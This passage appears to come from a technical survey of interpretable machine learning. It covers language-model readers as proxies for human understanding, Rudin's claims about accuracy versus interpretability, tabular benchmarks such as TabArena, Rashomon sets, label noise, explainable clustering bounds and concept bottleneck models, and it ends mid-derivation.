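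Language models are now common as stand-in readers, because they can answer thousands of questions about a system in the time a person takes to answer a few. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, used one to score several hundred models for tabular data. Their reader, GPT-4o, sees only the text that a model prints about itself, for example

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

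The reader then answers questions such as what the model predicts when *x*₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (the answer is 5.97), which input matters most, or which input would produce a given output. The researchers wrote 200 questions and used 43 during development. A model's score is the share of the other 157 that the reader answers correctly.

This method puts all types of model on one scale, which structural proxies cannot do. Linear regression scored 69% and a type of eight-leaf tree scored 66%. TabPFN, a pretrained neural network that was the best predictor among the standard methods, scored 17%. The explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per feature, scored 49%. People normally read that model as a set of graphs, so its low score may reflect the printed text more than the model.

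HingeEBM, a model that a coding agent wrote for the study, scored 71% and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN. Its average rank was 0.19 and TabPFN's was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. That would be a very small loss of capability, but the equation HingeEBM prints simplifies the calculation that makes its predictions. Someone who can answer questions about the equation may therefore not be able to follow a prediction on real data.

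### Whether language models read as people do

Different language models give similar scores for how easy a text is to understand. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.83 and 0.85. But the researchers say it is unclear how well the scores measure what people understand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses an automated reader in place of people, and relies on earlier work in which such scores rose with human ratings.

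Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had language models answer yes/no questions and explain their answers. People and language models then predicted the original model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted well without them and so had less to gain. The accuracy of the 28 human participants rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, so asking them whether they understood would have been misleading.

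The people saw only explanations by GPT-4, so the gains are not strictly comparable. On the questions that both answered, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if both had guessed at random. An analyst could reasonably use language models to discard weak candidates, but should test the rest on the people who will use them. The same caution applies to monitorability scores when a language model does the reading.

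Language models can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked them to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test cases where the classifier was wrong half the time. On several datasets, a model given only the task and the category names predicted more than 70% of the outputs. It must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, since always choosing the correct category would have scored 50%. Adding explanations changed the predictions little.

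Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" blocks this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation that only revealed which name belonged to each label, and it beat every real explanation of the same type. They recommend that every such test include a dummy like this, several readers, and tasks the readers cannot easily solve without help. The models they used as readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

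In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted another model's answers better when it was given the sentence that had most influenced those answers. Rewriting the evidence as smoother prose brought only very small gains. Only a test with people can show whether smoother prose would help them just as little.

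## Predictions from tables of data

Banks, hospitals and courts keep much of their information in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, or feature. A column such as age or number of late payments already means something to a reader, so interpretable models have their best chance of matching a black box on this kind of data. How close they come depends on how simple the model has to be and which black box it is compared with. The black boxes have improved a great deal since 2025.

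### Scoring systems, trees and additive models

A sparse scoring system is a short list of facts that each add or subtract a small whole number of points. Rudin shows one that estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years of release from prison. Four facts, such as being 18 to 24 years old or having at least two prior arrests, add a point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50% and 4 means 95.3%.

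Doctors have written hundreds of such lists by hand, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items to make one. An algorithm called RiskSLIM does this work by searching for the points *b*ⱼ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\right)+\lambda\sum_j \mathbf{1}[b_j\neq 0]$$

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of feature *j* for person *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 for a new arrest and −1 for none, and each *b*ⱼ is a whole number from −10 to 10. The first part is the usual error of logistic regression, and the second adds λ for every feature with nonzero points. Restricting the points to whole numbers makes the search hard, though RiskSLIM can finish in minutes with a moderate number of features. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is much easier but tends to produce a less accurate list.

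Most programs that build decision trees pick the question that helps most at each step and never reconsider it. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds. Asking about either condition alone doesn't help, so such a program may skip both, although asking about both would predict every default. Rudin warns that these methods can use 200 conditions where 5 would be enough.

An optimal-tree algorithm instead looks for the tree with the lowest total of training error plus λ times the number of leaves. Trying every tree would take too long, so the algorithm calculates the lowest total that any completion of a partial tree could reach. If it has already found a finished tree with a lower total, it discards the partial tree and everything that could grow from it. CORELS, which Rudin helped develop, does this for lists of if-then rules. On arrest records from Broward County,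 Florida, it found the best possible list in under a minute.

Additive models give up some brevity to fit the data more closely. Each feature gets a curve instead of a fixed number of points, and some pairs of features also get a surface:

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

*E*[*y*] is the expected outcome, *b* is a starting value, *f*ᵢ is the curve for feature *i*, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the surface for the pair of features *i* and *j*. The function *g* puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions can be added. For a price, *g* usually changes nothing, and for a probability *p*, it is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

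The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the best-known modern version. It starts with a flat curve for each feature and updates the curves one at a time. For each update, it fits a very small tree, using only that feature, to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the curve. It cycles through the features many times in these small steps so that no feature's curve captures the effects of other features correlated with it. It then freezes the curves, finds the pairs of features that would reduce the remaining error most, and fits a surface for each pair in the same way. After training, the developer can discard the trees and keep only the curves and surfaces.

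For the lender, an EBM might start an applicant at 1.2, add 0.4 for long-held accounts, subtract 0.9 for high debt and subtract 0.5 for the combination of high debt and a recent late payment. The total of 0.2 means a 55% chance of repayment. A loan officer can still read each value off a graph and redo the sum, and the pair term captures the effect of the combination, which a plain point score misses. However, an EBM cannot represent an effect that depends on three features at once, or on a pair left out of the model.

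### What Rudin claims

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She writes that when a table's features are naturally meaningful, complex classifiers such as deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list once the data has been preprocessed. She reasons that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data, so some of them are likely to be simple.

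She concedes that some fields may need a complete black box, although she had not come across such a field in her own work on high-stakes decisions. She also acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that black boxes are useful for finding out what accuracy is achievable. The stronger of her two policy proposals would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

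One of Rudin's two main cases is the rule list that CORELS found for Broward County. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin compares it with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors. The two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

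This shows that the courts could replace COMPAS with three rules at little or no loss, but it is a weak test of the general claim. COMPAS is secret because it is a commercial product, and experts designed it without using any standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. She also cites more relevant research, in which standard machine learning predicted re-arrest no better than interpretable models.

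The short list also requires fewer entries that could be mistyped, an advantage that a test on clean data would not show. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

Her other case is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organisers told entrants to build a black-box model that predicted default and then explain how the model worked. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes, and she reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box entries. The baseline was stronger in this case because other teams were competing to predict the same outcomes. But this is only one dataset, and credit data may suit simple models unusually well.

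### Benchmarks of interpretable models

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, which compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. It included an extensive search for good settings, for a total of 68,500 runs. The paper concludes that tabular data show "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability. This means that black boxes are not the only models that can be accurate, but they could still be somewhat better on average.

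*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 137 regression datasets (where the outcome is a number) and 79 classification datasets (where it is a category). But it tests only methods its authors consider interpretable, 16 in all, from linear regression to EBMs. Without a black box for comparison, the results can't be used to measure how much accuracy a developer loses by ruling black boxes out, though they do help with choosing among interpretable models. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best on regression, and no method was consistently ahead on classification.

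The benchmark also found an "interpretability tax", meaning that models that optimise for a sparse structure take longer to train. The comparison is only among interpretable models, so it does not show that they take longer to train than black boxes. In another benchmark, which includes both kinds of model, tuning an EBM took about 1,330 seconds per 1,000 rows. That was three times as long as LightGBM, a standard method that combines many trees, but a fifth as long as the highest-rated neural network.

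### TabArena in 2025

Those timings come from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs the same tests on EBMs and strong black boxes. They kept only 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined from earlier benchmarks, rejecting the rest for faults such as duplication, poor quality or not really being tables. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search, and each tunable method was tried with up to 200 random combinations of settings, which makes the tuning close to equal.

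TabArena ranks methods by Elo. Each dataset serves as a match, which the method with the lower error wins, and a random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000. These were the ratings of four methods in June 2025:

| Method | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
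| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |

The last column is for a weighted average of several tuned versions of the same method. Averaging EBMs that predict a number gives another additive model, because their curves can be averaged, though the averaged model may have more surfaces to read.

The EBM and LightGBM were level with default settings, but tuning added 244 Elo points to LightGBM and only 34 to the EBM. A comparison using only default settings could therefore have suggested that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy. The tuned EBM was 333 points behind the leader, which slightly overstates the gap because the leader was also ensembled. The tuned EBM was 239 points behind the best tuned method, CatBoost, and the ensembled EBM was 277 behind the ensembled RealMLP. By the Elo formula, those last two gaps mean the EBM would have the lower error on about one dataset in five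 or six.

Elo counts wins and ignores margins, so TabArena also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged over all datasets. Default LightGBM scored 13.3% and the default EBM 16.0%, although their Elo ratings were almost the same. The EBM won about as often but tended to lose by more. Tuning lowered the EBM's score to 15.0%.

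### Pretrained tabular models

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full leaderboard from October 2026, which has 99 entries on the same 51 datasets. The tuned EBM was rated 1220, close to its old rating, while the leader, Kumo-Tabular, was rated 1957. The EBM's predictions had not become worse, but its improvability had risen to 21.2% because the best error on many datasets had fallen.

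Kumo-Tabular and the methods just behind it are pretrained tabular models. In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) describe one from Google with about 400 million parameters. They trained it entirely on artificial tables, whose rows they generated from random diagrams of which variables influence which. Given a new table, the model takes in the rows with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the rest in one pass, without changing its parameters. This is about as far from a point score as a method can get, because it never produces a formula for the new table. A person who wanted to follow a prediction would have to trace 400 million parameters applied to thousands of rows.

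Elo ratings from different pools can be compared only roughly, so the apparent growth in the EBM's deficit between the two tables, from 333 points to 737, is only approximate. The calculation fits one set of ratings to the results of all the pairings at once. Real results never fit the Elo curve exactly, so adding opponents can shift the ratings of methods that have not changed. Tuned LightGBM was 214 points ahead of the tuned EBM in the first table but only 147 ahead in the second. TabFM's regression rating is 2055 in the pool of 67 methods that Kong and colleagues used and 2003 in the pool of 99.

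Comparing models within one pool is safer. In the October table, the ensembled RealMLP that led in 2025 is 255 points ahead of the tuned EBM, and Kumo-Tabular is 737 ahead. By the Elo formula, the EBM would have a lower error than Kumo-Tabular on roughly one dataset in 70. About a third of the 737-point gap therefore already existed with black boxes trained only on the dataset in question, and the rest came with pretraining.

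Improvability also depends on the pool of methods. The "best method" can differ between datasets, and adding methods can only lower the best error, sometimes by luck. Kumo-Tabular has an improvability of 4.4%. Someone who had to choose one method for every table would therefore reduce error by less than 21.2% by switching from an EBM. Judging by the averages, switching to Kumo-Tabular would probably reduce error by very roughly 18%, compared with 7% for the 2025 leader.

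The size of the gap also depends on the kind of outcome. The tuned EBM has 1105 points on regression, compared with 2395 for the leader, and 1268 on classification, compared with 1929. Measured by improvability, however, the gap is smaller on regression (16.9%) than on classification (22.7%). The black boxes win more consistently on regression, but by smaller percentages. The percentages are hard to compare, because TabArena measures error differently for the two kinds of task, and only 13 of the 51 datasets are regression.

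Requirements stricter than additivity reduce predictive performance further. Tuned linear models, which give each feature a single weight, have an improvability of 34.6% in TabArena's October table. TabArena doesn't include scoring systems or optimal trees.

### What the gap means on one dataset

If an EBM gets 90% of cases right, a 21.2% fall in its error rate raises that to only 92.1%. TabArena scores most two-way classifications by AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In one of its datasets, the task is to predict whether a driver will accept a coupon. The tuned EBM has an AUC of 0.807 there and the best single method 0.852, which is close to the average gap. Out of 1,000 pairs of one driver who accepted and one who didn't, the EBM ranks 193 in the wrong order and the other method 148, or 23% fewer.

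Other datasets are far from the average, as these results from 2025 show:

| Dataset | Measure | Tuned EBM | Best single method | Error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | AUC | 0.799 | 0.801 | 1% |
| Diamond prices | Typical error | $614 | $510 | 17% |
| Coupon offers | AUC | 0.807 | 0.852 | 23% |
| Airfoil noise | Typical error | 1.96 dB | 1.07 dB | 45% |
| Airline satisfaction | AUC | 0.986 | 0.995 | 64% |

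The credit data are probably the same data that FICO released for its competition, and they support Rudin's account of that competition. Even a linear model reaches 0.786 on them. The airline data have the largest relative gap in the table, but the absolute gap is only 9 pairs in 1,000, compared with 45 for the coupons. Whether 9 pairs matter depends on how the airline uses the predictions. On a dataset of health-insurance expenses, an ensembled EBM had a slightly lower error than any other single method, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between test splits.

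EBMs lose to the best black boxes on most tables, sometimes by a lot, which counts against a broad reading of Rudin's claim. But these results do not test her exact claim, which is about performance after feature engineering (constructing new, more informative columns), with analysts improving the data as they learn from the model. Erickson and colleagues ran every method without feature engineering and note that it could change the ranking.

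Black boxes benefit from feature engineering too. Kong and colleagues had a language model write new features for each dataset and gave them to TabFM without changing its parameters. TabFM's rating rose from 1769 to 1941 on classification and from 2055 to 2392 on regression. An EBM might gain more than TabFM from the same features, because a well-chosen feature can turn an effect of three features into a single curve. A full test of Rudin's claim would have to give the new features to both models.

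### Distilling a black box into an additive model

An EBM is trained from scratch on each table, while a pretrained model has already learned from a vast number of other tables. Distillation can transfer some of what the pretrained model, called the teacher, has learned to an additive model, called the student. The developer gives the teacher the rows with known outcomes and has it predict outcomes for many more rows, which can be real or artificial. The student then trains on those predictions. The record of a loan shows only whether the borrower repaid, but a teacher's estimate of an 83% chance of repayment also carries information about similar loans.

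How much this can recover depends on where the student's error comes from. Let *m* be the true expected outcome for each row, *a* the additive model closest to it, and *s* the student, which uses the same features and pairs as *a*. For squared error,

$$E[(m-s)^2] = E[(m-a)^2] + E[(a-s)^2]$$

The first term on the right is the loss from requiring an additive form, and it stays the same however good the teacher is. The second is the loss from learning the curves from limited, noisy data, and an accurate teacher can reduce it.

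The airline data have more than 100,000 rows, and the EBM's score hardly varies between test splits, so most of the gap probably comes from the first term. Distillation would recover little of it unless the developer also allowed more surfaces, which would make the model harder to read. Distillation is more promising on small tables, because curves fitted to a few hundred rows are noisy and pretrained models are especially strong on small data.

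It also matters which model makes the final predictions. If the lender uses the student, its curves show exactly how it reaches each score. If the lender keeps the teacher and presents the student as an explanation, which is the practice Rudin objects to, the two will sometimes disagree.

A student can closely match its teacher's predictions and still be no more accurate than an ordinary EBM. The fair test is to score the student and the ordinary EBM on real outcomes and report how much of the gap between the ordinary EBM and the teacher the student closes. On the coupon data, for example, the ordinary EBM has an AUC of 0.807 and the best black box 0.852. If that black box were the teacher and the student reached 0.820, distillation would have closed 0.013 of the 0.045 gap, or 29%.

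## How to tell in advance whether a simple model will be accurate enough

TabArena shows that an additive model loses almost no accuracy on some tables and a lot on others. Before spending weeks on an optimal tree or a scoring system, a developer can get clues about the likely loss from how many different models fit the data about equally well, how random the outcome is and how many rows there are.

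### The set of good models

The Rashomon set contains the models whose error is within a small margin of the best. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models *F* and a margin θ, the set contains every model *f* in *F* with

$$\hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta$$

where *L̂* is the error on the training data and *f̂* is the model in *F* with the lowest error. If the best tree is wrong on 20% of loans and θ is 1 point, the set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

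Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that a large Rashomon set, the set of models almost as accurate as the best one, probably contains a simple model. If simple models are scattered all over a map on which models with similar predictions lie close together, a large region of good models will include some of them, but a tiny region may include none. As an artificial example, if the simple models were a random sample of the complex ones and 1% of the complex models were good, about 460 simple models would be enough to include a good one with 99% probability. If only 0.001% were good, it would take about 460,000.

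In practice, simple models are not a random sample, so the formal result needs two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and models that are close together must have similar errors. If the simple model is at most a distance δ away, and the error changes by at most *K* per unit of distance, the simple model's error is at most *K*δ higher than the complex model's. The size of the Rashomon set determines how many accurate simple models the theorem guarantees.

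The condition about simple neighbours matters most. If it holds with a small δ, even the best model has an accurate simple neighbour, however few good models there are. If it fails, even a large set of good models may contain no simple one. For example, no plain point score comes close to a model in which a late payment matters only for people deep in debt. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) similarly describes the trade-off as arising when no accurate model is interpretable.

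A large set of nearly equally accurate models is weak evidence, on its own, that a simple model will be accurate enough. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that on simple images, such as handwritten digits, all the neural networks in a pool could fall within a small margin of the best. Yet on another set of digits, Breiman's single decision tree did much worse than a support vector machine. The measured size of the set also depended on what varied between training runs, and changing the networks' starting weights often gave smaller sets than changing the order of the training examples.

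For small decision trees, software can list every member of the set, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents an efficient method. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing the set is generally infeasible for other kinds of model. Researchers therefore often draw random models and count how many are good enough. Semenova, Rudin and Parr did this on 38 datasets, drawing 250,000 trees of up to seven levels for each split of the data. Even the ratios they call large were only about one good tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰. Purely random draws would almost never have found a good tree, so they drew mostly promising ones and corrected for that choice.

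Few practitioners would go to this trouble, but the same experiments suggest an easier indicator, which is whether different algorithms perform similarly. The researchers also ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on each dataset. Whenever the Rashomon ratio was large, all five performed within about 5% of each other. They sometimes also performed alike when the measured ratio was small, but that matters little to a developer, who needs only one accurate simple model. A bigger problem is that the margin θ was 5 points, so a model 4 points worse than the best still counted as good, while a lender may care about a single point.

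### Noisy outcomes

The Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that come close to the best one, is often large for tables about people. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise in the outcome. Whether someone released from prison is arrested again may depend on whether they find a job, which the table doesn't record. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so models that fit the training data well do worse on new data. Developers notice this during validation and switch to a simpler class of models, which has a larger Rashomon ratio.

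To test this, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the small trees in each Rashomon set. As they added noise, the number rose on average, and in a separate test on four datasets, the best tree depth fell. They say the link rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. The Rashomon ratio also compares simple models only with the best simple model, so the evidence that simple models can match complex ones comes from the validation step, where the simpler class does at least as well on held-out data.

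Noise also shrinks the measured gap between two fixed models, which is easy to calculate. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of cases with two possible outcomes, and a random fraction *r* of the test labels is then flipped. The model now scores on the cases it had right whose labels stayed the same, and on the cases it had wrong whose labels flipped:

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r = r + a(1-2r)$$

The gap between two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2*r*. This is what happens to a black box that is right on 90% of cases and a simple model that is right on 85%:

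| Labels flipped | Black box | Simple model | Gap | Extra errors by simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 50% |
| 10% | 82% | 78% | 4 points | 22% |
| 20% | 74% | 71% | 3 points | 12% |
| 30% | 66% | 64% | 2 points | 6% |

What the smaller gap means depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks recorded 20% of the outcomes wrongly, the simple model really is 5 points worse, but the measured gap is only 3 points. Dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2*r*, where *r* is the share of outcomes recorded wrongly, gives the true one. Semenova and colleagues cite reports that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy. At 38.5%, a true gap of 5 points would appear as only about 1.2.

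If the outcomes themselves are random, the measured gap between the simple model and the complex one is the real gap. Suppose some borrowers default because of illnesses that no model could have predicted from their applications. The lender then really does lose only 3 points by choosing the simple model.

The formula assumes the flips are random. If police record offences more fully in some districts than in others, a flexible model may learn that pattern and score better by predicting the records more accurately than it predicts the behaviour.

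A simple model will therefore probably lose little accuracy in predicting outcomes such as re-arrest and loan default, which fits the Broward County and FICO results. Rudin contrasts such problems with computer vision, where the label is not random because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. The outcomes in TabArena's coupon data also seem noisy, but the best method still clearly beats the additive model there.

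Noise also depends on which features the table contains. Defaults that look random given ten facts about an applicant may be fairly predictable from a full history of bank transactions. If better data lowered *r* from 0.2 to 0.1, the gap in the example would grow from 3 points to 4, even with the same two models. A black box might widen the gap further by using transaction details that a point score can't include. A lender that finds no loss on its current data should repeat the comparison when it collects richer data.

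### The amount of data

The loss from using a simple model can also change sign as the number of rows grows. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain this by splitting a trained model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}$$

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted class. Restricting the class can raise this error but cannot lower it. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. It is usually lower in a smaller class, which offers fewer ways to overfit.

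As an invented example, suppose the approximation error is 8% for a black box and 12% for a point score. Suppose also that with *m* rows of training data, the estimation error is 2/√*m* for the black box and 0.5/√*m* for the point score.

| Training rows | Black box error | Point score error | Loss from the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 18.0% | 14.5% | −3.5 points |
| 1,400 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0 |
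| 10,000 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 2.5 points |
| 250,000 | 8.4% | 12.1% | 3.7 points |

Requiring a simple model improves accuracy on the small table and reduces it on the large ones, so a pilot study with a few hundred rows could favor the wrong model. Real error curves are less regular. Dziugaite and colleagues note that when a flexible class can reach almost zero error, its estimation error on *m* rows may shrink in proportion to 1/*m* instead of 1/√*m*. On clean data, the black box can therefore become the more accurate model with fewer rows. Pretraining on tabular data probably also reduces the number of rows it needs.

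Even when an accurate simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, such as "approve if A and B, or C and D, or E and F". Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always learn an accurate rule in this form. A fast algorithm can learn an accurate rule in another form, a list of conditions that must all hold, each like "A or C or E". Such a list can express the same rule, but learning it takes more training data, and few people could read it because 20 yes/no facts allow up to 64,000 conditions.

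### Clustering and the worst case

Researchers can calculate the largest possible loss from requiring understandability for clustering, which sorts records into groups without using known outcomes, but not for most other kinds of model. In k-medians clustering, each of *k* groups has a centre, and the aim is to minimise the total distance from the records to their centres. The best groups often have boundaries that depend on many features at once. To make the groups understandable, a developer can require a decision tree with one leaf per group, whose questions each compare a single feature with a threshold, such as "is income above $50,000?"

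The price of explainability is the total distance with the best such tree divided by the total distance with the best unrestricted clustering. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians it is never more than

$$1 + H_{k-1}, \quad \text{where } H_{k-1} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k-1}$$

For ten groups, *H*₉ is about 2.83, so the bound is about 3.8. For 100 groups it is about 6.2.

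The proof analyses an algorithm that starts with the centres of an unrestricted clustering. It adds random thresholds, each separating some of the centres, until each centre has its own leaf. In the worst case, a record is at distance 1 from its own centre, and the other centres are at a very large distance *D*, each along a different feature. While *j* distant centres remain, the next threshold separates the record from its own centre with probability about 1/(*jD*). If it does, the record ends up about *D* from its new centre, so this step adds about *D* × 1/(*jD*) = 1/*j* to the expected distance. Summing over *j* from *k* − 1 down to 1 gives *H*ₖ₋₁.

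Gupta and colleagues also constructed datasets on which every threshold tree has a price of about ln *k*. This is close to the upper bound for large *k*, so the worst case is known almost exactly. For k-means, which uses squared distances, the worst-case price is much higher, growing at least in proportion to *k*.

Restricting a clustering to a tree typically increases error by far less than these bounds allow. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) tested k-medians on 14,970 artificial points in ten clusters. The best trees had 1.000 times the error of the baseline clustering, and trees with random thresholds averaged 1.967 times. On breast-cancer data, the best tree had 0.985 times the baseline error, which the paper says is possible because the baseline clustering may not have been the best one.

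Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020), in *ExKMC*, found that k-means trees with one leaf per group had a total squared distance from points to their group centers 5–30% higher than standard clustering. Allowing two to four times as many leaves reduced the difference to 1–2% on eleven datasets. The exception was a set of small photographs, probably because single pixels are poor features for describing a group.

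The bound covers every possible dataset, including ones designed to make threshold trees perform badly, so it guarantees a worst case but doesn't predict how well a tree will do on a particular dataset. To predict that, a developer can look at how well single features separate the clusters. For each pair of clusters, Fleissner and colleagues find the feature on which the centres are furthest apart relative to the spread of the data. If this separation is large enough even for the least separated pair, the tree's clustering error is provably close to that of the best unrestricted clustering. A developer can calculate the separation from an ordinary clustering before building a tree.

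### A test to run first

For prediction from tables, a developer can get a rough forecast in a day or so, before building the final interpretable model:

1. Write down the largest acceptable loss and set aside test cases.
2. Fit a logistic regression, a small tree, an additive model, boosted trees and a pretrained tabular model, with light tuning. Calculate the gap between the best acceptable simple model and the best black box, with an uncertainty interval for paired cases.
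3. Repeat with a quarter and then half of the training rows, using several random subsets. A gap that widens with more rows will probably keep growing as data accumulate.
4. If the recorded outcomes may be wrong, get a second, independent record for a few hundred cases. If each record is wrong at a rate *r*, they will disagree on 2*r*(1 − *r*) of cases, so 32% disagreement means that *r* is 0.2. Divide the gap by 1 − 2*r*.
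5. If richer data are on the way, add them for the cases that already have them and measure the gap again.

A small gap in accuracy between a simple model and a complex one is strong evidence that a simple model will be accurate enough, because the developer already has one that is. A large gap is weaker evidence that no simple model will be, since an optimal decision tree or better features might close it.

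Suppose the lender tests its models on 5,000 loans and the additive model is 1 percentage point less accurate than the boosted trees. If exactly one of the two models is right on 5% of the loans, the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.4 to 1.6 points. A lender that can accept a 2-point loss can use the additive model, but one that can accept only 1 point needs to test on more loans. If the gap was 0.2 points when the models were trained on a quarter of the records and 0.6 when they were trained on half, it grew by 0.4 points with each doubling. A lender that expects to double its records should therefore plan for a gap of about 1.4 points.

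## Image classifiers that reason through concepts or examples

A photograph is also a set of numbers, but the individual numbers mean nothing on their own. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, each the brightness of one colour at one point. If a bird in the picture moves slightly to the left, many of those numbers change but the species doesn't. A person could recompute a point score over pixels, but would learn nothing from the weight on the green value in row 80, column 112.

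Developers therefore let a neural network turn the pixels into something people recognise, and require only the last step to be understandable. That step can use named concepts, such as "black wings", or similarities to parts of known examples. The conversion from pixels remains a black box in both designs. This requirement is weaker than the one a point score meets, and meeting it does little to help people understand the classifier if the concepts or similarities don't mean what they seem to mean.

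### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a classifier into two parts. The first, *g*, predicts a list of concepts from the image, and the second, *f*, predicts the label from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, *g* scores ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and *f* turns these scores into a grade for the severity of arthritis. Only the training images need concept labels and grades.

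There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training teaches *f* from the true concepts, so in use it meets prediction errors that it never saw in training. Sequential training fits *g* first and then teaches *f* from *g*'s predictions, which lets *f* allow for those errors. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

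where *L*_Y is the error on the label and *L*_C the error on each concept. A small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that helps it predict the label.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no attributes for the birds. Each classifier started from a backbone, a pretrained network that does most of the image processing. They used ResNet-18 for knees and Inception-v3 for birds. Knee grades run from 0 to 3, and the error is root mean square error.

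| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black box, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Black box, trained on concept labels too | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The black box in the last row is the fairer baseline for the joint model because it also learned to predict the concepts, as a side task, without having to base its label on them. Against it, the joint model is 0.007 better on knees, which is within the variation between training runs, and 3.7 points worse on birds. The ordinary black box had less information to learn from, and against it the joint model has a larger advantage on knees and a smaller loss on birds, of 2.4 points.

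The difference between the two tasks probably comes from how much information the concepts leave out. Radiologists assign the knee grade by looking at these same features, so the list leaves out little, but a list of 112 attributes may not be enough to distinguish two similar sparrows.

The amount of data matters too. With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential model did as well as the ordinary black box did with all of them. On birds, the joint model had a slight advantage only when training images were scarce. Koh and colleagues explain the saving with a simplified case in which all relationships are linear and the concepts contain everything relevant to the label. For large training sets, the bottleneck's excess error (its error above the best achievable), divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

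$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

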